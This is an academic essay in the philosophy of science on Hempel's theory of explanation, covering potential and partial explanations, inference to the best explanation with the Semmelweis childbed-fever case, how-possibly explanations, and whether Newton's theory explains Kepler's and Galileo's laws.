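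Salmon thinks that the 1961 result revealed a technical defect which tinkering could repair. That seems right about the informal idea, although Morgan's result suggests that the repair is harder than it looks. The counterexamples rely on irrelevant premises, and the premises about Hempel and Quine are all true (if everyone is imperfect), so they would be a problem even for an account of explanation that never mentioned potential explanations. They show that R1 and R2, as Hempel and Oppenheim stated them informally, don't capture the form of an explanation, because nothing in them requires the premises to be relevant. But they give no reason to doubt that the false story about the rubber wire has that form. One modern approach is to change the logic. In *Mathematical Explanation by Law*, Baron develops a D-N account of how mathematics explains physical facts, and his final version appeals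 to relevance logic, which puts tighter limits on what follows from what.

### What else goes when truth goes

Hempel and Oppenheim warned in a footnote that a potential explanans with true sentences is not always an explanans under (7.6). The school board whose members all happen to be bald is an example. "Every member of this board is bald" is essentially generalized, and together with "Harry Smith is a member" it satisfies (7.8) as a potential explanans for Smith's baldness. Both premises are true, but the argument does not satisfy (7.6) because the sentence about the board is not a theory. It mentions a particular board and does not follow from anything more general. The 1948 definition of a potential explanans therefore omits two requirements, truth and lawlikeness.

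Hempel closed this gap in 1962 by requiring the general premises of a potential explanation to be lawlike. He also said that neither the explanans nor the explanandum need be true. In 1965 he said this only of the explanans. The difference matters when the conclusion is also false, as in "All rubber conducts electricity; this eraser is rubber; therefore this eraser conducts electricity". This argument is a potential explanation under the 1962 wording. The 1965 wording can be read either way, since it does not exempt the explanandum from having to be true, but R4 never covered the explanandum. Like the 1962 wording, (7.8) does not require $E$ to be true.

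Dropping R4 also allows contradictory premises, which R4 excluded because they can't all be true. For example, the premises could be that all copper conducts electricity, and that this wire is copper and does not conduct. In standard logic a contradiction implies everything, so these premises imply that Mount Everest is snowcapped. The general premise is lawlike and testable, and the deduction needs it because the sentence about the wire is not contradictory on its own. By either the 1962 or the 1965 wording, this argument is therefore a potential explanation of why Mount Everest is snowcapped.

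The formal definition does better here because of its third condition. If $T$ and $C$ contradict each other, then $T$ also contradicts every set of basic sentences that implies $C$. If $T$ contradicts itself, it is compatible with nothing. And if $C$ contradicts itself, any set that implies $C$ is contradictory too, and so implies $E$. In each case the third condition fails. Kaplan's definition needs no such condition, because it requires true premises. But if we turn it into a definition of potential explanation by deleting the word "true", the copper wire again counts as explaining the snow, so we have to require consistency separately.

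### Sketches and partial explanations

An account can fall short of an explanation without containing anything false. In the autumn of 1946, the price of cotton fell so sharply that the exchanges in New York, New Orleans and Chicago had to suspend business. Newspapers traced the fall to a speculator in New Orleans who began to sell because he feared his holdings were too large, and smaller speculators panicked and followed him. Hempel and Oppenheim observed that this account relies on regularities about supply and demand and about how people protect their money, and that nobody could state these regularities precisely.

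Hempel calls an account like this an *explanation sketch*. In a passage that *Explanation Sketches* (1965) quotes, he describes it as a more or less vague indication of the relevant laws and conditions, which needs further research to fill it out. He compared a causal claim that leaves its laws and conditions indefinite to a note saying that a treasure is hidden somewhere. The newspaper story may be true in every detail, but it is not a potential explanation, because the fall in price does not follow from it. The story about the rubber wire is a potential explanation even though its premises are false, because everything in it is definite and the conclusion follows.

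A *partial explanation* implies less than it is supposed to explain. Hempel takes his example from Freud, who found that he had written "Thursday, October 20th" in his notes under the correct date in September. Freud had just come back from holiday to find few patients, and one patient had written that she would arrive on 20 October. He concluded that the slip expressed a wish for that day to come sooner. Even if we grant a law that slips of the pen always express some strong wish of the writer, it follows only that Freud would make some slip that expressed his wish, not that he would write that date in that place. The argument is a potential explanation of this weaker fact, but not of the slip as Freud described it.

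Partial explanations can also be worthless. If we can explain why a thing is $F$, we can explain why it is "$F$ or $G$", and this is formally a partial explanation of why it is $G$, whatever $G$ is. Hempel mentions this in a footnote and leaves open what makes some partial explanations fruitful. He insists only that partial explanations are presented as explaining more than they do.

### "Would explain it, if true"

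Hempel could drop truth from his account because, on his theory, an explanans explains by implying the explanandum, and false sentences can have implications too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* contrasts this theory, which considers only logical form, with Salmon's, on which explanations require real processes and entities.

On a causal theory like Salmon's, it is much less clear what would be left of an explanation without its truth. Suppose that a blow from a knee explains the spilt ink because the blow caused the spill. If the knee never touched the desk, there was no blow to cause the spill, so the false story lacks the causal connection as well as truth. A causal theorist must instead use "potential explanation" to mean a story that *would* explain the spill if it were true.

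Many philosophers now define a potential explanation of a fact as a hypothesis that would explain the fact if it were true. *Why it doesn't matter whether the virtues are truth-conducive* (2014) uses this definition. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, similarly writes of the hypothesis that would, if correct, best explain the evidence. He adds that not every hypothesis would explain every observation. For example, whatever colour ravens are, their colour would not explain why the sun rises tomorrow.

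We can call Hempel's reading structural and this one conditional. If we keep Hempel's theory of explanation, the same arguments nearly always count as potential explanations on both readings. An argument that satisfies R1 to R3 would still satisfy them if its premises were true, and it would then satisfy R4 as well.

They can differ when a law mentions particular objects. Bode's formula is about distances from the sun, so it could only be a derivative law. If Neptune and every other planet had turned out to be exactly where the formula puts them, the formula would have been true, but it might still have been a coincidence, like the baldness of the school board. In that case it would not have explained the distance of Uranus. So whether the account from 1810 "would explain if true" depends on *why* the formula would have been true, and the account doesn't settle that.

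If we adopt a causal theory, the two readings disagree more often. The deduction of a flagpole's height from its shadow has the right structure and true premises, but on a causal theory it doesn't explain the height. It is therefore a potential explanation on the structural reading but not on the conditional one. "The butler killed him with an axe" would explain Jones's death if it were true, so it is a potential explanation on the conditional reading. But it states no law and is not an argument, so for Hempel it is at most an abbreviation of a potential explanation.

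The conditional reading has its own difficulty. Suppose that Jones died at noon from a blow with an axe, and that a detective who has not yet seen the body wonders whether Jones swallowed poison at breakfast, in a dose that kills anyone within a day. He had not, but if he had, the axe would still have killed him at noon, before the poison could work, so the poison would not have explained his death. Taken literally, the definition implies that the poison was not even a potential explanation, although the detective was surely right to consider it.

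If the hypothesis can include the causal claim itself, as in "poison killed Jones", the definition excludes almost nothing. "The full moon killed Jones" would also explain the death if it were true, and "the colour of ravens makes the sun rise" would explain the sunrise. It seems better to suppose that Jones did swallow the poison, set aside whatever the detective has yet to find out, and ask whether the poison would then account for the death. But this makes a potential explanation depend on what somebody knows. Hempel accepted that dependence for statistical explanations and thought he had avoided it for deductive ones.

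The structural reading does avoid it. "Jones swallowed the poison; everyone who swallows that dose dies within a day; therefore Jones died within a day" is a valid argument whether or not Jones was killed with an axe. For the same reason, if Jones had swallowed the poison and then been killed with an axe within the day, Hempel's definition would count the argument as a true explanation of his death.

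## What potential explanations are used for

A detective investigating Jones's death has to work with several accounts of it, most of them false, until someone finds out what killed him. Scientists are in the same position whenever they investigate something they can't yet explain. Sometimes they pick out one potential explanation as probably true, and sometimes they use one only to show that a surprising thing could have happened.

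### Inference to the best explanation

An astronomer finds that the light of a star is shifted towards the red and concludes that the star is moving away from the earth, though the red shift does not entail this. Lipton describes the astronomer's reasoning as inference to the best explanation, because she infers the hypothesis that would, if correct, best explain what she has seen. The star's motion explains the red shift, and the red shift is her main reason for believing that the star is moving. Lipton thinks this circularity is harmless, since a hypothesis can explain an observation and also be supported by it.

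The inference has to start from potential explanations. In his 2004 book on the subject, quoted in Apologetics315's *Book Review* (2010), Lipton says that we infer that the best available potential explanation is an actual one, rather than inferring the best actual explanation. Since actual explanations are true, a rule for choosing among them would be useless to the astronomer, because she would have to know which hypotheses were true before she could apply it. Such a rule would also imply that nobody who follows it ever infers anything false.

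None of this is a reason to drop R4. The astronomer concludes that the star's motion *is* the explanation, and if the star is not moving away, she is wrong. The distinction also partly answers Bertrand's objection that philosophers compare how much rival views explain, although the rivals can't all be true. The philosophers may only be comparing how much each view would explain if it were true.

There are too many potential explanations to consider them all. Someone who finds snowshoe tracks infers that a person walked past, but a trained monkey on snowshoes would also explain the tracks. Lipton therefore restricts the choice to "live options", the potential explanations that our background beliefs make plausible enough to take seriously. So the live options depend on what people already believe, even if Hempel's definition of a potential explanation does not.

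Hempel's definition doesn't help much with choosing from the list either. Lipton says that if explaining the evidence only means entailing it with the help of a law, inference to the best explanation turns into the older view that a hypothesis gains support whenever something deduced from it proves true. That view counts far too much as support. For example, "All ravens are black" entails "all ravens are black or the sun will rise tomorrow". The sunrise makes the second sentence true, so on this view it supports the hypothesis about ravens.

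"Best" might mean the *likeliest* explanation or, in Lipton's word, the *loveliest*, the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely but not at all lovely. Lipton thinks scientists do infer the explanation they judge likeliest, but this doesn't explain how they judge likeliness. His more interesting claim is that they use loveliness as a guide to it. He lists several features that make an explanation lovely, including wide scope, precision, simplicity, a description of the mechanism, and the unification of facts that had seemed unrelated. He admits that philosophers don't agree on how to analyze some of these, including simplicity.

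He makes more progress with questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?" Roughly, a good answer gives a cause that made the difference. Heat explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass. Untreated syphilis can explain why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a partial paralysis, if Jones never had syphilis, but not why Smith rather than Doe developed it if Doe also had untreated syphilis.

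### Childbed fever in Vienna

Lipton's main example is the work of Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician at the Vienna General Hospital in the 1840s. The hospital had two maternity wards, and many more women died of childbed fever in the first than in the second. Hempel, who told the story in his textbook *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966), gives these death rates:

| Year | First ward | Second ward |
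|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 8.2% | 2.3% |
| 1845 | 6.8% | 2.0% |
| 1846 | 11.4% | 2.7% |

Semmelweis considered at least six potential explanations and rejected them all.

| Suggested cause | What counted against it |
|---|---|
| An "epidemic influence" over the whole district | It should have affected both wards. Women who gave birth in the street on their way to the hospital also died less often than women in the first ward. |
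| Overcrowding | The second ward was more crowded, partly because women tried to avoid the first. |
| Poor diet or general care | These were the same in both wards. |
| Rough examination by medical students | The midwives in the second ward examined women in much the same way. When the hospital halved the number of students, deaths fell briefly and then rose higher than before. |
| Terror of the priest, who walked through the first ward with a bell on his way to the dying | The priest agreed to come by another route without the bell, and deaths did not fall. |
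| Giving birth lying on the back, where women in the second ward lay on their sides | The first ward changed to the side position, and deaths did not fall. |

Lipton stresses that Semmelweis ruled out hypotheses whose proposed causes did not differ between the wards, which eliminates the first three. But the priest and the birth position did differ, and either would have explained the contrast if it had been the cause. Semmelweis could reject them only by changing each practice and counting the deaths.

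Early in 1847 a student's scalpel cut his colleague Jakob Kolletschka during an autopsy, and Kolletschka died of an illness that looked like childbed fever. Semmelweis concluded that matter from the corpse had killed him. Doctors and students often came to the first ward straight from dissecting corpses, while the midwives in the second ward did no dissection. That spring Semmelweis made everyone disinfect their hands with chlorinated lime before examining a patient. In 1848 the death rate was 1.27 per cent in the first ward and 1.33 per cent in the second. His hypothesis now explained two contrasts, one between the two wards and one within the first ward before and after the disinfection.

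Loveliness may not have guided Semmelweis. Woodward (2024), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, holds that finding explanations is a goal of science in its own right, but that showing an explanans to be true takes evidence that discriminates between it and its rivals, not just the fact that it would explain things well. The last two rows of the table fit this view well, since Semmelweis's reason for rejecting the priest hypothesis was not that another offered more understanding. Lipton could reply that the results of these trials also needed explaining, and that only the hypothesis about the corpses explained them all. Aizawa (2025), in *Lipton and Inference to the Best Explanation*, doubts that virtues such as scope and simplicity help much in interpreting a single experiment. In any case, the experiments would have given someone who had never heard of explanatory virtues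 just as good a reason to draw the same conclusions.

### The best of a bad lot

In 1846, before Kolletschka's death, no hypothesis on Semmelweis's list was true. An official commission investigated the deaths that year and blamed rough examination by the students, which may well have been the best explanation anyone had thought of.

This is the danger that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry*, raised in 1989 as an objection to the whole method. We can compare only the hypotheses that somebody has proposed, and the winner may be merely "the best of a bad lot". Anyone who believes a hypothesis must at least think it more likely true than not, and coming first in a ranking doesn't show that. Suppose three rival hypotheses have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The first is the best of them, but there is a 0.65 chance that all three are false. In general,

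$$P(H_1) \le P(H_1 \lor H_2 \lor \dots \lor H_n),$$

so nobody can reasonably think $H_1$ more likely true than not without thinking the same of the claim that the truth is somewhere on the list.

Van Fraassen does not believe that evolution could have given humans a natural talent for thinking of the right hypotheses. The moths of industrial England became dark because the light ones were easier prey, not because moths had begun to produce more dark offspring. In the same way, our ancestors' survival doesn't make our newest theories likely to be true. He doesn't say that it is irrational to believe something because it explains a lot, but he thinks it is irrational to adopt this as a rule.

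Lipton's simplest answer is to change the rule so that we may infer the best explanation only if it is good enough. In *Is the Best Good Enough?*, Lipton (1993) also argues that the objection fails on its own terms. As he reconstructs it, the objection is that scientists can reliably rank the theories they have but have no reason to think any of them is true. On this view, they are like someone who wants to know whether a runner will win the Olympics but knows only that he is the fastest miler in Britain. A ranking is often not enough in practice, either. A doctor considering a drug with serious side effects needs to know how likely it is to work, not just that it is more likely to work than any other drug.

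Lipton first argues that scientists don't need a complete list of competing theories. They can compare a theory with its negation, and one of those two must be true. If they rank reliably, the one they rank higher is probably true.

Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, answers that the negation of an explanation usually explains nothing. If you come home to a broken lock and missing valuables, a burglary would explain this, but "there was no burglary" would not. An explanation therefore beats its negation if we judge them by how well they explain. By that standard, the commission of 1846 was entitled to conclude that rough examinations caused the fever, because "rough examinations do not cause the fever" does nothing to explain why so many women were dying.

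Still, Lipton is right that scientists do test claims against their negations. If nothing harmful had travelled on the doctors' hands, disinfecting them should not have cut the death rate to about a ninth of its 1846 level. But that comparison relied on what people would expect if each claim were true, not on how much understanding each claim offered. It also supported only the modest claim that the hands carried something harmful, not that the harmful matter had to come from corpses, and it didn't have to. Semmelweis and his colleagues once examined a woman with a festering cancer and then twelve other women without disinfecting their hands again, and eleven of the twelve died. He widened his hypothesis to cover decaying matter from living bodies. Louis Pasteur did not identify the bacterium, a streptococcus, in patients with the fever until 1879.

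Lipton's second argument is that the objection contradicts itself. Scientists use background theories to rank new ones, and they could not rank reliably if the background theories were badly wrong. These background theories were once new theories that came first in a ranking. So if scientists rank reliably, there must often have been true or nearly true theories among those they ranked.

Dellsén replies that "reliable" has two possible meanings here. It may mean that scientists rank theories according to the evidence. Van Fraassen can grant that scientists are reliable in this sense, because evidence can mislead and their background theories may still be false. It may instead mean that scientists rank theories by how close they are to the truth, which nobody should grant. For example, when Alfred Wegener proposed in the early twentieth century that the continents move, the evidence arguably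 favoured fixed continents and did not turn in his favour until the 1950s or 1960s. Wray, in *The Argument from Underconsideration as Grounds for Anti‐realism* (2008), also denies that the objection is inconsistent in the way Lipton claims.

Jonah Schupbach offers a different defence, arguing that no form of inference can guarantee good conclusions from bad material, so a bad list of explanations is not a flaw in the inference. Dellsén discusses this defence and gives a counterexample. A person hears scratching and the patter of little feet in the wall, and their cheese keeps disappearing. They have thought of only three explanations: an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of these, but it is very improbable. The premises of the inference are therefore true but give no good reason to accept its conclusion.

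I think this refutes the simple rule, but not every version of it. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, would let people use the rule only once they have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations. This limits its use to late in an inquiry, when they already know a good deal about the subject. Someone who knows about mice would then not have to conclude that the prank was the explanation.

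### How something could have happened

The philosopher of history William Dray drew attention to the second use in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957). In his example, a radio announcer says that a baseball is going to hit high up on the fence, and then that the fielder has caught it. Listeners who know that the fence is twenty feet high can't see how anyone could have caught the ball. The fielder had run up the ladder of the scorekeeper's platform. This explains how the catch was possible but doesn't show that he was bound to make it, since he could have dropped the ball or stayed on the ground. Dray concluded that explaining "how possibly" is a different task from explaining "why necessarily".

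Hempel agreed in 1965 that the tasks differ, but he attributed the difference to the questioner's beliefs. People ask how something could possibly have happened when their other beliefs seem to rule it out. A good answer shows that one of those beliefs is false, or that the beliefs don't rule it out after all. Suppose a friend's teaspoon melted in a cup of hot punch. We may only need to point out that some metals, such as Wood's alloy, melt at that temperature. For a full explanation of the ordinary kind, we would also have to establish that this spoon was made of such an alloy.

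If an event seemed improbable rather than impossible, people may have been right to think so. When the liner *Andrea Doria* sank after a collision, people asked how this could have happened to a ship with experienced seamen and the most advanced safety devices. Their assumptions may all have been true and may have made the sinking very improbable. In that case, the answer has to add facts that make it less improbable.

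Hempel thought there was something right in John Passmore's view that anyone who answers a how-possibly question, other than by guessing, is sketching an ordinary explanation. His only amendment was to allow for statistical explanations as well. But one of Hempel's own examples counts against Passmore. Someone who believes that spilt salt always brings bad luck within three days may ask how he could have spilt some and escaped it. The answer is that his belief is false. Hempel says that no explanation of why he *had* to escape is available, so this answers the question without sketching an explanation.

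Later philosophers often use "how-possibly explanation" for something more speculative than Dray's example, in which the fielder really did climb a ladder. Carl Craver, in *When Mechanistic Models Explain* (2006), applies the term to loosely constrained conjectures about what sort of mechanism might produce a phenomenon. He thinks these conjectures help scientists search for the mechanism but are not adequate explanations. They improve as they fit more of what is known about the mechanism's parts and how those parts work, and the aim is an account of how the mechanism actually works.

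Alisa Bokulich, in *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes* (2014), objects to the idea that adding detail turns a possible explanation into an actual one. In some dry regions, bands of vegetation alternate with bare ground, so the land looks striped from the air. Simulations produce similar stripes if plants help their near neighbours, for instance by keeping water in the soil, and compete with plants further away. Scientists may have good reason to think that plants in a particular place interact in this way without knowing which detailed process is responsible. The abstract account can then be an actual explanation while the more detailed ones are still only possible.

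Philippe Verreault-Julien, in *How Could Models Possibly Provide How-Possibly Explanations?* (2019), treats these accounts as an achievement in their own right. In his view, they establish claims of the form "possibly, p because q". This is easy to confuse with "q would explain p if q were true", which is the conditional reading of a potential explanation. With $\Diamond$ for "possibly", the two are

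$$\Diamond(p \text{ because } q) \qquad\qquad \text{if } q \text{ were true, then } p \text{ because } q$$

Either can be true without the other. "Ordinary steel melts in hot punch" would explain the melted spoon if it were true, but the laws of nature rule it out. For all the detective knew, the poison had killed Jones, but Jones never swallowed it, and if he had, the axe would have killed him first.

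"Possibly, p because q" is also a claim that can be false, and it means only that q could explain p. Someone who defends R4 therefore need not object to it.

The support such a claim needs depends on what "possibly" means. If it means "for all we know", q and its explanatory link to p need only be consistent with what we know. That may be enough to put a hypothesis on the detective's list, but it is not enough to answer Dray's question. Someone who knows nothing about metals can say that, for all he knows, silver melts in hot punch. But silver melts at about 960 degrees Celsius, so he has not shown how a spoon could have melted. Wood's alloy melts at about 70 degrees, and anyone who uses it in an answer needs evidence of that. He needs evidence about the spoon only if he claims that it did melt because it was made of Wood's alloy.

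Hempel's example of the night sky shows that an explanation of how something could happen may not give the main reason it does happen. In 1826 the astronomer Heinrich Olbers argued that the whole sky should be extremely bright day and night, given a few simple assumptions, one of which was that the universe is static. Hempel explained the dark night sky by the expansion of the universe, which greatly weakens the light of very distant stars. This shows how the sky could be dark, but cosmologists now think the main reason it is dark is that the universe has a finite age, so the light of most distant stars has not had time to reach us.

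## Must the thing explained be true?

Olbers had an argument that the night sky should be bright. Since the sky is dark, nobody takes the argument as an explanation of why it is bright. The requirement that the thing explained be true seems too obvious to state, and Hempel's four conditions don't include it. Deductive explanations don't need it, because R4 requires the premises to be true and, as Hempel noted in 1962, the conclusion must then be true too. The dark sky therefore shows that at least one of Olbers's assumptions is false, but not which one.

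In a statistical explanation, true premises don't guarantee that the explanandum is true. In Hempel's streptococcus case, every premise could be true even if Jones had died. If true premises were enough, the cure rate would then explain a recovery that never happened. An account of statistical explanation therefore has to require separately that the explanandum be true.

### What a why-question takes for granted

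People often name the thing to be explained with a noun, as when they ask for an explanation of the aurora borealis. Hempel argued in 1965 that such a request has a clear meaning only if we can restate it with "why". For example, we might ask why auroras normally appear only at high northern latitudes, or why they are brighter and more frequent when sunspots reach their maximum. Unlike an aurora, the statement that follows "why" is either true or false.

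Hempel said that a question of this kind normally presupposes that the statement is true. He contrasted it with why-questions he called epistemic. If a forecaster says that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic and somebody asks "Why should this be so?", they want reasons to believe the forecast and have not granted that it is true. Similarly, a detective can ask why anyone thinks Jones drowned without granting that he did. If Jones died of an axe wound, an overturned boat may still be a good answer to the detective's question, but it doesn't explain why Jones drowned.

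The two kinds of question are easy to confuse because an answer to one is often an answer to the other. Hempel thought that any adequate explanation of an event also gives grounds for believing that the event happened. But grounds for believing that something happens need not explain it. Measurements, for example, can give us excellent grounds for believing that the direction of the earth's magnetic field varies over the day and over the centuries, without explaining why it does.

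When the presupposition is false, the best response is usually to correct the question. One of Hempel's sample questions is why the moon looks much larger near the horizon than high in the sky. If someone asks why it *is* much larger there, we should tell them that it isn't, and perhaps explain why it looks that way. Popper (1996) makes the same point about flying saucers in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, which reprints an essay of 1957. There is little point in asking for an explanation of flying saucers when they may be entirely imaginary, and perhaps only the *reports* of them need explaining. In both cases, a true explanandum replaces a false one close to it.

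Bromberger held that a why-question with a false presupposition has no correct answer. Van Fraassen developed this idea in 1980. On his theory, someone who asks why P always has some alternatives to P in mind, so the full question is "Why P rather than Q or R?" It presupposes that P is true, that the alternatives are false, and that at least one truth is relevant as a reason for P rather than the others. If any of these is false, the right response is to reject the question.

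A question can be bad even when its explanandum is true. Feyerabend, in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962), describes Aristotle's principle that all motion needs a continuously acting source. Someone who accepts this principle will ask what keeps a stone moving after it is thrown. The stone does keep moving, but in Newton's physics it needs no force to do so. A Newtonian therefore rejects the question as the Aristotelian means it.

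The word "because" also suggests that explananda must be true. "Jones drowned because his boat sank, but he didn't drown" sounds like a contradiction, and so does "Jones drowned because his boat sank, but it didn't sink". "Because" therefore seems to be factive about both the thing explained and the thing that explains it.

The two sides behave differently in questions, though. Suppose someone asks, "Did Jones drown because his boat sank?" A natural answer is, "No, the boat never sank. He fell off the pier." If Jones is alive, a plain "no" is misleading, and we would normally object that he didn't drown. Speakers take the explanandum for granted while discussing whether the proposed reason is true.

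People are also stricter about the explanandum than about the explanans when they use the word "explain". Some will say that the phlogiston theory explained why things burn, although there is no phlogiston. But because wood does burn, hardly anyone would say that a theory explained why it never burns, however ingenious the theory was. Usage is therefore stronger evidence that the explanandum must be true than that the explanans must be.

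On Hempel's analysis, "q because p" implies that both p and q are true, without a separate rule that the explanandum must be true. He takes it to mean that p is the case and that there are laws from which q follows, given p and perhaps other conditions the speaker takes for granted. If p, the laws and those other conditions are all true, q must be true too.

### Events that were derived but never happened

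In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the physicist Pierre Duhem describes a test of F. E. Neumann's assumption that polarized light vibrates parallel to its plane of polarization. Otto Wiener deduced from this assumption that a polarized beam, reflected from glass at 45 degrees and crossing the incoming beam, should produce alternating dark and light bands. He set up the experiment, and no bands appeared.

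The derivation can't be a true explanation of the bands, because there were no bands. At least one of its premises must be false but, as Duhem stresses, the experiment doesn't show which. Wiener blamed Neumann's assumption, but Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep it and instead give up the premise about which kind of energy measures the brightness of light.

The false premise may be an assumption about circumstances rather than a law. Hempel notes that when astronomers predict a planet's position, they also assume that nothing will disturb it in the meantime. If an unexpected comet struck Mars, their prediction would fail even if every law they used was true.

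Wiener's derivation is a failed prediction. Under Hempel's 1962 wording, it can also be a potential explanation, which needs neither a true explanans nor a true explanandum. This rule is better than one that requires a true explanandum. Before the experiment, a physicist could reasonably ask whether Neumann's assumption would explain the bands if they turned up. If potential explanations needed true explananda, nobody could have answered the question without first doing the experiment.

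Some failed predictions are not even potential explanations. A person who predicts rain on Tuesday only because it rained on the last ten Tuesdays has cited no law, so on Hempel's account their reasoning would not explain the rain even if it came.

### Newton against Kepler and Galileo

All this becomes harder when the thing to be explained is a law. The standard example of such an explanation is Newton's account of the laws of Kepler and Galileo. Kepler's three laws are as follows:

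- Each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus.
- The line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.
- The cube of a planet's mean distance from the sun, divided by the square of its period, is the same for every planet.

Galileo's law is that a freely falling body has a constant acceleration. Three claims about these laws are each plausible:

- Newton's theory explains them.
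- To explain a law is to deduce it from true premises.
- Newton's theory contradicts them.

They can't all be correct. If true premises imply a law, the law is true and contradicts none of them.

Duhem argued for the third claim in the early twentieth century. He was disputing Newton's belief that he had derived the theory of gravitation by generalizing from observed regularities. If we treat the sun as fixed, Kepler's laws imply that a force pulls each planet towards the sun, while no force acts on the sun. But by Newton's principle, any two bodies attract each other. The planets must therefore pull on the sun and on one another, so the forces calculated from this principle differ from those that Kepler's laws require. Duhem concluded that "if Newton's theory is correct, Kepler's laws are necessarily false."

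The errors were too small for Kepler to notice, because the sun is so much heavier than the planets. Duhem held that Newton's theory got its support from these errors. Astronomers calculated how far each planet should stray from Kepler's ellipse and compared the results with what they saw. They found Neptune by working backwards from the motion of Uranus.

Kepler didn't write as though he meant his laws only as approximations, so the conflict can't be removed by reading them that way. Tufts University's *Kepler's Planetary System and the Rudolphine Tables* (2014) quotes him as calling the third law "absolutely certain and exact". He did say in a letter of 1625 that Mars, Jupiter and Saturn showed an irregularity that would take centuries of observation to analyse. A more careful defence is therefore that his laws describe how the planets would move if they did not disturb one another.

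Popper showed that this would not save the third law. Consider a single planet and the sun, with no other planets to disturb them. Let $a$ be the mean distance between them, $T$ the planet's period, $m_0$ the mass of the sun and $m_1$ the mass of the planet. In suitable units, Newton's theory implies

$$\frac{a^3}{T^2} = m_0 + m_1,$$

whereas Kepler's third law is

$$\frac{a^3}{T^2} = \text{constant}.$$

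These agree for all the planets only if every planet has the same mass or has no mass. Neither is true, and Popper adds that a body with no mass would not obey Newton's laws of motion.

The difference is largest for Jupiter, which has about 1/1,047 of the sun's mass. Its value of $a^3/T^2$ should therefore exceed that of a very light planet by roughly 0.1 per cent. Jupiter takes about 4,333 days to complete its orbit, which should be some two days less than Kepler's law implies.

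The conflict with Galileo is even smaller over short distances. According to Newton, gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the earth's centre. If $R$ is the earth's radius and $g(h)$ is the acceleration at height $h$, then

$$\frac{g(h)}{g(0)} = \left(\frac{R}{R+h}\right)^2 \approx 1 - \frac{2h}{R}.$$

The Earth's radius is about 6,371 kilometres, so over a fall of 100 metres the acceleration changes by about 0.003 per cent. Without air, such a fall takes about four and a half seconds, which is about 0.00006 seconds longer than it would take if gravity had its ground-level strength all the way. For a body that starts falling from 400 kilometres up, gravity is more than 11 per cent weaker at the start than at the ground, so Galileo's law gives plainly wrong results.

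Feyerabend used this example against Hempel. As long as the height of the fall is a nonzero fraction of the earth's radius, however small, Newton's theory and a correct description of the earth imply a law that differs slightly from Galileo's and contradicts it. To deduce Galileo's law, we would need a false premise, such as that the earth's radius is infinite.

Feyerabend saw two possible responses. We can say that Newton's theory does not explain Galileo's law, or we can say that it does and give up the requirement of deduction. He thought the choice between them was largely a matter of terminology, but it affects whether the explanandum must be true. On the second response, Newton's theory explains why falling bodies have a constant acceleration, even though their acceleration is not exactly constant.

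One could also make Galileo's law true by definition. Duhem discusses the philosopher Édouard Le Roy, who held that no experiment can refute the law because "falling freely" simply means falling with constant acceleration. If a body's acceleration varies, something must be interfering with its fall. But this would leave Newton with nothing to explain, since a definition is true whether or not there is gravity. It would also mean that, by Newton's theory, no body near the earth ever falls freely, and we would still want to know why dropped stones fall with nearly constant acceleration.

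### Explaining why a law nearly holds

Hempel kept the requirement of deduction but changed the conclusion to be deduced. In 1965 he said that, strictly speaking, Newton's theory implies only that Galileo's law holds approximately within a limited range. He called this an *approximative* explanation of the law.

The deduction has two steps. First, Newton's theory implies a law of its own, on which a small body falling towards a uniform sphere accelerates in inverse proportion to the square of its distance from the centre. Hempel says that the theory explains this regularity in the strict deductive sense. Second, we add the earth's mass and radius and treat it as a uniform sphere. It then follows that the acceleration is very nearly constant over short falls near the ground. (The earth is not exactly a uniform sphere, but that is a problem for the truth of the premises, not of the conclusion.)

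With the figures above, the conclusion might be

> In any fall of up to 100 metres near the ground, without air resistance, the acceleration varies by less than 0.01 per cent.

Hempel's "approximative explanation" of Galileo's law is an *exact* deduction of the claim that the law is approximately correct. That claim, the explanandum, is true even though Galileo's law is false.

Hempel's phrase "approximative explanation of Galileo's law" is a little misleading because it suggests that the false law is still the explanandum. His account of the aurora gives a better way to put it. "Galileo's law" is a noun phrase, so we have to ask what the "why" question is. We should reject the question of why falling bodies have exactly constant acceleration, because its presupposition is false. Newton's theory does answer the question of why their acceleration is so nearly constant.

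Hempel saw the same pattern elsewhere in physics. Light bends slightly around obstacles, so the law that it travels in straight lines is not strictly true, but the wave theory implies that the law is very nearly true in a limited range of cases. Such a theory can also explain why people came to believe the inexact law, if they had tested it only where it nearly holds. In 1962 Hempel added that the theory explains the deviations too. This is a strong reason to prefer his choice of explanandum, because an explanation of why every planet moves in a perfect ellipse would rule out the departures that led astronomers to Neptune.

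Feyerabend complained that philosophers had made deduction a necessary condition of explanation and then, when he showed that it failed, told him that everybody knew explanation was only by approximation. He found this idea "too vague and general" to replace the theory it was supposed to rescue, and thought it contained subjective elements.

The first complaint fails once someone states the range and the margin of error, as in the claim about falls of up to 100 metres. "Less than 0.01 per cent" is not vague, and R1 still applies in full. The second complaint is partly right. Newton's theory doesn't determine how close is close enough, and countless other laws also fit short falls to within 0.01 per cent, including one on which the acceleration *decreases* very slightly on the way down. We single out Galileo's law because it is simple and because people believed it. But these facts about us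 affect only which question we ask, not whether the answer is true or follows from the theory.

### Putting a better law in its place

The other solution is to treat the corrected law, rather than the old one, as the explanandum. Popper wrote of Newton's theory and the older laws that "it corrects them while explaining them". On his view, the original task was to deduce the older results, but Newton succeeded by deducing better ones that are numerically very close to them. One such corrected law is $a^3/T^2 = m_0 + m_1$ for a planet and the sun.

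Popper thought the contradiction counted in the new theory's favour. He worried about explanations whose only evidence is the thing they explain. For example, someone might say that the sea is rough because the god Neptune is angry, and offer the rough sea as the only evidence of his anger. A theory that contradicts the old law can't just restate it, and astronomers can test its corrections separately.

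Exact deduction of the old law is a poor test of explanation. It rules out Newton's theory but allows the worthless derivation that troubled Hempel and Oppenheim, in which Kepler's laws are deduced from Kepler's laws combined with Boyle's law.

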